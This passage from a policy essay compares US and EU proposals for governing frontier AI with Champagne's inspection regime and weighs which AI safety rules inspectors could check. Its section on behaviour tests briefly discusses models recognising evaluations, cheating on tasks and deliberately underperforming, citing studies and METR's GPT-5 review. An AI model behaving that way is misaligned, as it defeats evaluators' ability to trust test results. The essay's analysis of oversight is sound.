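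In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a federally overseen standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

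Losing access to the American market is the closest AI equivalent of losing the Champagne name, and would probably hurt more. The rule would apply to foreign and open models too, so a developer could not avoid it by staying out of the scheme. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. In Champagne, by contrast, the SGV can know exactly how an inspector will measure the herbicide strip without making the measurement less useful.

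Hassabis's proposal is weakest on the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and a company that expected to fail would have a strong incentive to find fault with them. It is also unclear how the government would approve the body's rules, as opposed to overseeing the body generally.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that rival executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk praised the proposal. It also reported that critics worried the biggest companies would use such rules to entrench themselves.

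Days later, news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. According to Claims Journal, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and both AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks buy AI models but are also targets for hackers who use them, so they would have a reason to resist a lax rule on cyberattacks. The growers and houses in the Comité Champagne have similarly conflicting interests over the price of grapes. But banks have no special reason to press for strict rules on biological weapons.

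The administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had stalled by late August, as Hess (2026) also reported in *US still pinning down AI approach*. The July plan had left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Even a signed order might have had limited effect, because a president cannot give a private body powers that no act of Congress supports.

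### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Six companies signed a two-page agreement with Trump on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Its title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though the White House also calls it an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

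- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This commitment most resembles the SGV's work, because competitors would be drafting a common text. But no public authority has to approve what they produce, and a company that has not signed can ignore it. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

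The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that it currently has no enforcement mechanism. House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the announcement included none. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but pointed to questions it left unanswered.

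The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
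| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the agreement |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems fair, up to a point, because a company without an auditor in January will plainly have missed a date it accepted.

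The terms are still loose. The auditor deadline covers only hiring, and Stan notes that no date is set for finishing the audit. Auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so it is unclear what they will check at first. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which the companies and the government have not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The standards due in January are "internal", which suggests that each of the six companies could have its own.

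### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill takes up one part of their earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the 269-page draft, released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

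The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. One sponsor says it would apply to a handful of companies, chosen partly by how much they spend on AI research and development, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Spending is easier to verify than a model's capabilities, but the rule could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop.

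Private assessors with government licences would examine the developers and report to an under secretary, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The public could not obtain these reports under freedom of information law. The assessors would have broad immunity from lawsuits, with a narrow exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill would put independent checking into law, which the Joint Commitment does not do. It is less like co-regulation, because Congress would set the main requirements and the industry would have no formal right to draft them.

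LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The bill's prospects look poor because, according to Duball, Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject and Congress is at an impasse.

Two other proposals are closer to direct regulation than to the Champagne model. A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers of the largest models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency, modeled on aviation safety, that could block a model's release from the start. He later outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026),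 including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Blocking training would go further than INAO's powers, since INAO judges rules and has no say over whether a particular grower may plant a vine that meets them.

### The closest match

The table sets the main arrangements beside the Champagne specification.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who approves | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | What it lacks |
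|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne specification | SGV | INAO, then ministers | Everyone using the name | Possible loss of the name | – |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Commission | Signatories; the AI Act binds other suppliers too | Fines or removal from the market, under the Act | Industry drafting; a compulsory text |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN-CENELEC committee | Commission | Companies that choose to use them | Loss of the presumption of compliance | Compulsory force; a focus on frontier models |
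| State laws | Each company | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Civil penalties | A common text; an approving body |
| Federal review framework | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Formally, nobody | No formal penalty | Industry drafting; a public text; legal force |
| FARO | Board of industry and independent members | Federal agency, by veto | All frontier developers | Unspecified | Legal existence; a penalty |
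| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with developers' help at first | Unspecified federal overseer | Volunteers, later all frontier models in the US | Eventually, no US release | Legal existence; a clear approval step |
| Joint Commitment | The six signatories | Nobody | The signatories, "morally" | Nothing announced | Approval; legal force; a penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Congress | Developers with large research budgets | Includes a narrow right to sue | Industry drafting; passage into law |

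Of the arrangements that already apply to frontier AI, the EU code is closest to the Champagne model. It is a common text that a public authority assessed and could have replaced, and breaches of the duties it explains can lead to substantial fines. It lacks the model's most distinctive feature, because experts drafted it rather than the industry. That may be a strength, since the experts could consult developers about what was workable without letting them decide how strict the code should be. If the code proves practical, the case for having the industry draft the rules will be weaker.

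Of the proposals, the FARO is closest to the Champagne model, if it reaches its later stage and writes common standards. Adding Hassabis's rule on market access would give it a penalty. Requiring an agency to approve each standard, rather than only allowing it to veto them, would complete the match. All of this would need an act of Congress.

The Joint Commitment involves most of the right companies, but legally it is closer to the Champagne houses' union of the 1880s than to the appellation of 1936. Its signatories have promised to meet and agree on standards, so they could draft the rules in a co-regulatory system. That system would also need an agency with the power to send their draft back, and the administration's one known attempt to create something like it stalled in August.

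## What makes the rules binding on producers and on AI developers

A producer who breaks a Champagne production rule usually loses the right to call the wine Champagne, because the French state reserves the name for wine that meets the specification. Even Moët & Chandon would struggle to charge its usual prices for a bottle labelled only as sparkling wine.

Even in wine, officials don't always rely on the label alone. They are stricter about wine from grapes above the maximum yield or from vines that are too young. Producers must send this wine away for industrial use, according to INAO's *Dispositions de contrôle communes à l'ensemble des Appellations d'Origine Viticoles* (2026), the control rules for all French appellation wines. The state probably wants the surplus removed because cheap wine from the same vineyard would be very easy to pass off as champagne.

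### Who checks the producers

Anyone who wants to make champagne first needs an authorisation. To get it, the producer describes its equipment and agrees to follow the specification, check its own work, let inspectors in and pay for their visits.

Much of the checking relies on records. INAO's *Modifications du cahier des charges de l'AOP « Champagne »* (2026) requires pressing centres to record the time and weight of each grape delivery and then, for each load, the varieties, the grower's name and the volume of juice. At least 48 hours before bottling, a producer must tell the inspection body and the customs service how much wine and sugar it will use, and it must report the number of bottles as soon as it has finished. These records can reveal whether a house has bottled more champagne than its grapes could have yielded.

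The SGV, the growers' union, also inspects producers but cannot punish them. It must report any producer who refuses an inspection, repeats a breach or fails to correct one. The outside inspectors work for an association called AIDAC. The union proposes the inspection body and INAO approves it, as it did AIDAC in 2008, according to *AOC Champagne*, a guide by the wine merchant Pépites en Champagne. But the inspection body also audits the union's inspections, normally twice a year, and a serious failure can lead INAO to withdraw its recognition of the union, under INAO's *Recueil des orientations du Conseil des agréments et contrôles* (2026).

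Outside inspectors normally arrive unannounced and may give at most 14 days' notice. The common control rules list herbicide use among the points to check, so AIDAC has a basis for measuring the 40-centimetre strip even though the specification's table omits it.

AIDAC reports its findings, and INAO's director decides the penalty. The mildest is a warning. INAO can also strip the name from particular batches of wine, order a full inspection at the producer's expense, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which stops the producer from making any champagne. Producers have 15 days to respond and can appeal. INAO's *Recueil des orientations du CAC* (2024) classifies turning an inspector away as a serious breach, for which a producer can lose the authorisation.

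Public totals for inspections and sanctions in Champagne are hard to find. INAO's *Bilan de l'activité sur les contrôles* (2022) gives an idea of the scale by listing minimum inspection rates that INAO was considering for French appellation wines. Under one option, inspectors would check at least 20% of active growers each year, including at least 4% checked by an outside body, which in Champagne is AIDAC. For Champagne's 16,460 growers, that would mean about 3,300 checks a year, about 660 of them by AIDAC. On average, AIDAC would check each grower once in 25 years. Inspection at that rate deters violations only if the penalty is heavy or somebody else is likely to notice them.

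### A case of crates and a case of fraud

The penalty can be heavy. On 25 August 2020, AIDAC found the producer SAS Chopin using grape boxes without the required drainage holes. Within 36 days, INAO had withdrawn the Champagne name from everything the company had pressed that year on one 8,000-kilogram press. By the specification's ratio, each full load of such a press yields 5,100 litres of juice for champagne, enough for about 6,800 bottles. The company argued that it had used the boxes because of Covid-19 and that the grapes had spent only four minutes in them. The local administrative court upheld the penalty (Tribunal administratif de Châlons-en-Champagne, *SAS Chopin*, 2022), and the company appealed (INAO, 2022).

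Outright fraud can lead to prison. In September 2025 a criminal court in Reims sentenced the winemaker Didier Chopin to 18 months in prison, with another 30 months suspended, for making and selling fake champagne. It also fined him €100,000 and his holding company €300,000, and he appealed, according to Decanter's *Fake Champagne*. Vinetur's *French winemaker jailed for large scale counterfeit Champagne scheme* (2025) names the holding company as SAS Chopin, the same name as in the crates case. The court found that Chopin had added gas and flavourings to still wine from Spain and France. Vinetur's *French winemaker accused of massive Champagne counterfeiting faces verdict* (2025) reports that he told the court he had sold 500,000 to 600,000 bottles. Malay Mail's *Bubble burst* (2025) reports that the court also barred him from the champagne industry for at least five years.

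The allegations came from a former and a current employee, according to The Connexion, and prosecutors waited for a file from state anti-fraud officials before opening an inquiry. Losing the name is no threat to somebody selling Spanish wine as champagne, because that wine never had a right to it. The name's value makes losing it a strong penalty for honest producers, but it also makes fraud profitable. Champagne therefore needs criminal law as well as inspections.

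Customs officers deal with misuse of the name at the border. In October 2021 they held a shipment of soda from Haiti at Le Havre because its labels read "Couronne Fruit Champagne". The Comité Champagne had all 34,968 bottles destroyed under a court order in 2023, according to Unifab (2023), a French anti-counterfeiting association.

The anti-fraud service checks wine on sale, including in shops and restaurants. Results it published in 2025 led to headlines that 30% of French wine producers used unfair practices. The Syndicat des Côtes du Rhône (2025), a growers' union in another region, objected that the service had mixed different kinds of checks, so the figure is a poor guide to how often producers cheat. Criminal cases are much rarer. INAO (2026) reports that it was following 21 across all its quality labels in 2025, three of them in the north-east, which includes Champagne.

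### A safety label for AI

The closest equivalent of this system for AI would be a protected safety label. A public authority would approve a standard, and only developers that met it could use the label. A developer that rejected the label would lose customers who wanted assurance or whose insurers required it. These might include banks and hospitals, and losing them would be serious for some developers. But the developer could still sell the same model to everyone else.

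Selling sparkling wine without the Champagne label works well because buyers know that it isn't champagne, pay less for it, and bear most of the loss if it is poor. But a satisfied buyer of an unlabelled AI model could use it to help make a biological weapon. The victims would have had no part in the purchase, and a label could not have warned them.

A label could even take away most of an unlabelled AI developer's business and hardly reduce the risk, because the customers who stay may include the most dangerous ones. If a wine producer lost 950 of its 1,000 customers to a labelled rival, the number of disappointed drinkers would fall by about 95%. But if an AI developer lost as many, the 50 who stayed might include the few who wanted a model with weaker safeguards, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

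A label could still be useful for qualities whose absence mainly hurts the buyer, such as reliability. It is too weak for catastrophic risks, because it only restricts what a developer may call a model, and the developer can still build and sell the model without the label. Rules for these risks have to govern what developers do, just as French law requires producers to get rid of surplus wine.

### Government contracts and protection from lawsuits

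Governments could refuse to buy models from developers that did not follow the standard. The United States could arrange this fairly quickly. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that the executive branch could make compliance a condition of federal contracts while it waited for Congress to create a permanent regulator.

A developer that refused to follow the rules would lose government revenue, and perhaps sales to contractors that preferred one model for all their work. A company that earned most of its money from consumers could accept that loss. Chinese developers would have few American government contracts to lose, and someone who publishes a model's weights (the trained numbers that others need to run it themselves) may have none. The government would also lose the use of any model it refused to buy, and officials might well make an exception if that model were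 the best available for defence.

A liability shield would limit what a developer had to pay in court if its model caused harm, as long as it had followed the approved standard. A developer that refused the standard would face the full claim. This could give a strong incentive to a rich company that expected frequent lawsuits. The incentive would be much weaker for a company with few assets, a foreign company beyond the reach of the courts, or an anonymous group that published model weights and disappeared.

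The incentive the shield creates is also weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, so its owners have little reason to care how far a claim exceeds the company's value. Rules based on developers' knowledge could also be workable but insufficient, so a company might follow the standard faithfully and still cause a disaster. Its victims would then have a smaller claim than they would without the shield.

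### Access to computing power

A frontier developer needs a very large number of specialised chips to train a model and more to serve its customers. If the law barred chip suppliers and data centres from serving developers that refused the standard, those developers could not train their next models. Unlike withholding a label, this penalty could take effect before a dangerous model existed.

Champagne's pressing centres must record whose grapes they press, which is a modest precedent for AI. A cloud company could similarly record who uses its chips and report any unusually large training run. Only a few companies operate computing facilities large enough for such runs, so inspecting them would be much easier than visiting 16,000 vineyards.

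Some of the largest developers own their data centres, though, and will not deny themselves access, so the law would need to restrict their use of chips directly. A foreign developer could train its models in its own country, or rent chips in another that did not apply the rule. The restriction would also do little about a model whose weights were already public, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. If the rule covered only training runs above a certain size, a developer that found a method needing less computing power could stay below the limit.

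Thomas would fund the regulator through a charge on providers of computing power, who would pass it on to their customers. Customers running foreign or open-weight models on American infrastructure would then contribute too. The providers' billing records could also help the regulator find companies that had never registered with it.

### Permission to deploy

The strongest market-based penalty would bar a developer from releasing a model without approval. A developer that refused to comply would lose all lawful sales of that model in the country. The export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 showed how quickly such a penalty can work. The government lifted them after informal negotiations, as Thomas recounts. The episode also showed the drawback of a penalty without published rules, because the developer has to negotiate with officials to find out what they want.

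An authority whose only penalty was a ban might hesitate to use it against a company on which thousands of businesses depended. Thomas also proposes lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model and stricter monitoring of repeat offenders. Champagne also has a range of penalties, so INAO could punish SAS Chopin over one press without closing the company.

Requiring permission to deploy could also bind foreign developers. Under Thomas's plan, cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the regulator had certified it. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. Thomas accepts that a determined individual would still find a way to use an uncertified model, but expects the plan to cover most business use, which makes up most of the volume and much of the risk.

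Rules are harder to enforce for models with public weights, because anyone can copy the weights and the original developer may have no sales to lose. Thomas would put the duty on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The government would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies could deploy only those. Each company would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

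This would probably work well for a bank, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it would do very little about a terrorist running a downloaded copy on rented chips abroad. French customs could stop 34,968 bottles of soda because they were heavy and had to pass through a port, but a model's weights are only a large file. A country would have to stop the weights of the most dangerous models from becoming public, and could do that only for developers within its reach. Thomas envisions each country eventually testing its own companies' models and recognising the others' approvals, as Google has also suggested.

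### Models that stay inside the company

A developer might never release its most capable model, and instead use it internally to write software or to do the research that leads to the next model. A grower who broke the rules but kept the wine to drink at home would harm nobody else. But thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do damage through the company systems it had access to.

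A label, a government contract and permission to deploy have little force when the developer isn't trying to sell the model. A strict rule on release could even make the problem worse, because if approval took months, a developer would have more reason to keep its best model inside the company and use it there without a check.

Some proposals cover internal use. Thomas would require models that only their developer uses to pass safety evaluations too, and would have auditors examine the choice of training data and the training itself. California's frontier AI law takes a smaller step by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

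A rule on internal use would need a penalty that did not depend on selling the model in question, such as a threat to the company's other products. In Champagne, INAO can take the name from one batch of wine, but it can also stop a producer's whole champagne business by withdrawing its authorisation. Similarly, a developer that ran an unapproved model internally could lose permission to sell its approved ones. That penalty would be severe for a company that depended on its sales, but much weaker against one that had rich investors and no products, or one that expected its internal model to be worth more than its present sales. For those companies, the law would need to restrict computing power or make unapproved training and use offences in themselves.

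The regulator would also have to know that the model existed. A developer could give notice before a large training run, as a Champagne producer gives 48 hours' notice before bottling, and inspectors could compare the notice with records of chip and electricity use. A company trying to hide a model might falsify those records or spread the work across several sites. Its employees would be much harder to fool, and they might be the first to report the deception, as in the Chopin fraud.

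## Whether AI safety can be written as rules an inspector can check

Inspectors can check most of Champagne's production rules with a tape measure, scales or records. A few AI safety rules would be about as easy to check, such as a duty to report every very large training run. The most important rules, about what a model can do or how it will behave, are much harder to check.

### Process, result and management rules

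*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. Technology-based rules specify the equipment or methods a firm must use. Performance-based rules set an outcome the firm must reach or avoid, and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan to control them, and usually to follow the plan.

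American meat inspection shows why a government might want a management rule. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which reveals little about bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to have a plan identifying the points in its production line where it could control contamination. The plant sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and records its response when a measurement exceeds the limit. Officials don't approve the plan in advance, but they can read the records, take samples and act against a plant whose plan falls short.

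Coglianese and Lazer argue that result rules work well when the government can measure the harm cheaply, and that process rules work well when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. If neither is true, there is a good case for management rules, because they use what the firm knows about its own operations.

Process rules suit Champagne's growers because they all tend the same kind of crop, with methods that change over decades. The leading AI developers also resemble one another at any given moment, but their technology changes within months. Nobody can easily measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. For these reasons, one would expect governments to choose management rules for AI, as California, New York and the EU largely have.

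### What inspectors check in Champagne

Most of the specification's rules are about process. For example, a press may handle no more than six loads in 24 hours. Producers may not bottle the wine for its second fermentation before 1 January after the harvest, and must then wait at least 12 months before removing the sediment. Growers must let the foliage reach at least 0.6 times the distance between the rows.

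There are fewer result rules. The wine must have a natural alcohol content of at least 9%, and no more than 10 grams of fermentable sugar per litre after the second fermentation. A laboratory can measure both quite precisely. The wine must also pass a tasting, which depends more on judgement. Management rules are rarer still. One requires producers to monitor the quality of wine in the reserve, without specifying how.

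For every entry except one in INAO's table of the main points to check, inspectors read documents, look at the site or do both. The exception is the laboratory analysis and tasting of the finished sparkling wine. INAO's control rules also require producers to keep their own records long enough for inspectors to judge compliance since the last outside visit. An inspector who comes once in many years can therefore check more than what is in the cellar that day.

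These checks can produce errors. For example, a producer could falsify a bottling date to make a wine look older. But the inspection body and customs already hold the bottling declaration, so the false date would have to match their copies.

Process rules are enough in Champagne partly because winemakers have a good idea of how each step affects the wine. If they are wrong about a step, the result is dull champagne. AI developers don't have a comparable understanding of how to make a model safe, and a mistake could do far more harm.

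### Sorting the AI rules

The same three categories cover the main safety rules that governments and companies have adopted or proposed.

| Rule | Kind | What an inspector can check | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties above a computing threshold | Process | Chip, electricity and billing records | The count is a poor guide to danger |
| Security of model weights | Process | Access controls, logs and test break-ins | A better thief might succeed |
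| Required evaluations | Process | Which tests the company ran, on which version and how thoroughly | The tests may be bad ones |
| Limits on capability or behaviour | Result | Test results | The test may miss what the model can do |
| Incident reports | Management | Reports, compared with internal logs | Companies may not notice or report incidents |
| Following a published framework | Management | The company's records, compared with its promises | The promises may be vague |

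A computing threshold is the easiest of these to verify. If a company runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of full speed for 60 days, the total is about 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If the chips actually ran at 30% or 50% of full speed, the total would be a quarter lower or higher. An inspector could narrow that range with the company's logs and check the logs against its electricity bills.

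The larger error is treating the number of operations as a measure of risk. Google, which proposed 10^26 only as a stopgap, considers that count both too broad and too narrow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. This position seems right for a rule that decides which companies an inspector visits first, but a company below the threshold may still have a dangerous model.

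Security rules are also fairly practical to check. An inspector can find out who has access to the model's weights, whether one employee could copy them without a colleague's approval, and whether the system would record the attempt. The regulator can also hire people to try to steal the weights, and the company must fix any weakness that lets them succeed. Even if they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might succeed.

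A rule requiring evaluations can specify much of how companies run them. It could set a minimum number of attempts, require testers to have the same tools as a determined user, and make the company test a version of the model without its usual refusals. The company could also file a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that an inspector could confirm that the company tested the model it released. Champagne's pressing centres already follow process rules of this kind, and an inspector could check an AI company's compliance from records without deciding whether the model is safe.

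Whether an inspector can check rules on incident reports and published frameworks depends more on their wording. An inspector could check a company's logs against "Report any successful escape from a test environment within 15 days", but INAO would probably send back "Take appropriate measures", as it did the first herbicide draft, because it gives an inspector nothing specific to look for. Even with good wording, it is much harder for an inspector to find incidents a company didn't report than to read the reports it filed.

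### Why test results make poor limits

A capability limit would be the most direct safety rule. It might prohibit developers from releasing a model that can do a certain dangerous thing. To enforce it, the regulator needs a test that remains useful for at least as long as the rule is in force.

AI benchmarks often don't stay useful for long. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of them correctly. GPT-4 answered about 86% correctly in 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the top, so that their scores no longer distinguish them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* names saturation as one reason there is no settled science of assessing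 frontier models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tried to avoid this problem by measuring "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's well-known chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

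On METR's original chart, the length of task that frontier models could complete had doubled every four months. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

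The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the measured horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 20 hours could then have a true horizon of about 9 to 46 hours. At the original chart's pace, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. A forecaster can tolerate that error, but a company whose model measured just over a legal limit would contest the result.

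Tasks without checkable answers are even harder to assess. Human judges can score such work, but they are slow and may disagree. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. This suggests that regulators cannot yet rely on AI to design their tests.

Another approach is to measure what people can do with a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A regulator could use the same design to test whether a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory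 task that resembles a dangerous one. This would measure the risk more directly than a benchmark does, but it takes many hours of people's time, and the pilot covered only one task.

### Tests of behaviour

Limits on behaviour raise a further difficulty, because a model may behave well in most situations and very badly in a few. Suppose a regulator ran AI agents through 25 scenarios to see how often they cheated on tasks, and barred any model that cheated in more than 5% of runs. If all the scenarios counted equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4% and pass, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model could be far more dangerous if that one scenario were common in real use. Once the score had legal force, developers would also have a reason to train their models on similar scenarios.

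A model that passes every test may still fail many times in use. If it passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail on 300,000 of them. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

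The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use may be false. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time if shown one of each, compared with 92% for people. A model that can recognise a test could cheat on it, though being able to recognise one doesn't mean that it will.

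METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. To be confident that its measurements weren't misleading, METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". The method therefore depends on the model's reasoning being readable and the company's answers being true. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

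A certificate can also go out of date. A bottle of champagne changes slowly, but a developer may retrain an AI model after release or connect it to new tools. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that one-off certification fails for systems that change between measurements.

### Do audits only certify paperwork?

Because results are hard to measure, several current proposals begin with procedural audits, in which an auditor checks whether a company followed its own procedures. A substantive audit checks whether the model and its safeguards meet an outside standard.

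Critics can reasonably object that a procedural audit certifies only paperwork. A company could write an undemanding framework, follow it fully and pass, and the public might take the result as evidence that the model was safe. Coglianese cautions in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies will not always greatly change firms' performance.

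In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that has written a plan faces a payoff *M* from carrying it out, which may be negative, and an expected penalty *P₂* for leaving it undone. A firm that cares only about money carries out the plan if *M* > −*P₂*. Suppose an AI developer's plan includes a safeguard that would cost $40 million more than it saved, so that *M* is −$40 million. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even if the state were certain to detect a single violation, the developer would save at least $39 million by not adopting the safeguard. If it had left the safeguard out of its plan, it would save the whole $40 million and pass the audit honestly.

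Planning rules can still work when *M* is positive, because a firm that has to study a problem may find a solution that pays for itself. A Massachusetts law relies on this by requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals without requiring them to carry out the plans. Protecting model weights from theft probably fits this pattern, since the weights are among a developer's most valuable property, but delaying a profitable model because it might help somebody make a weapon does not.

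Defenders of procedural audits reply that the records make better rules possible later. Bommasani and colleagues, who find that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science, recommend "evidence-generating policy" for this reason. The history of French wine offers some support for this argument. France made growers declare their harvests from 1907, decades before Champagne had a maximum yield, and nobody could have enforced a maximum without knowing how much each grower had picked. AI audits could similarly record the number of attempts in each test, the incidents that followed release, and how well the tests had predicted those incidents. After a few years, a standards body would have some basis for deciding how much testing is enough.

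This will happen only if companies record the same things in the same way and the standards body can see the underlying data. Google's plan to give auditors a fixed set of documents, such as model cards (the summaries developers publish about their models), seems too narrow for that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies currently give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

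Substantive audits are already possible to some extent, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR had extensive access to the company and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is a sensible term for any audit contract. Still, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. An auditor with good access can therefore reach a useful, informed opinion, but not a measurement that an authority could compare with a legal limit.

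On balance, procedural audits seem worthwhile, as long as nobody presents them as proof of safety and the standards body has a deadline for turning their findings into substantive rules. Without a deadline, companies could easily stay at the procedural stage indefinitely.

### Rules that could bind now

An authority could already enforce rules that require a frontier developer to:

- give notice before a training run above a set size, and keep the chip and electricity records
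- apply a minimum set of security controls to model weights, and let outsiders try to break in
- run specified tests on the version it intends to release, with a minimum amount of effort, and keep the raw results
- report defined incidents within a fixed number of days
- carry out the specific promises in its published framework
- answer evaluators' questions truthfully.

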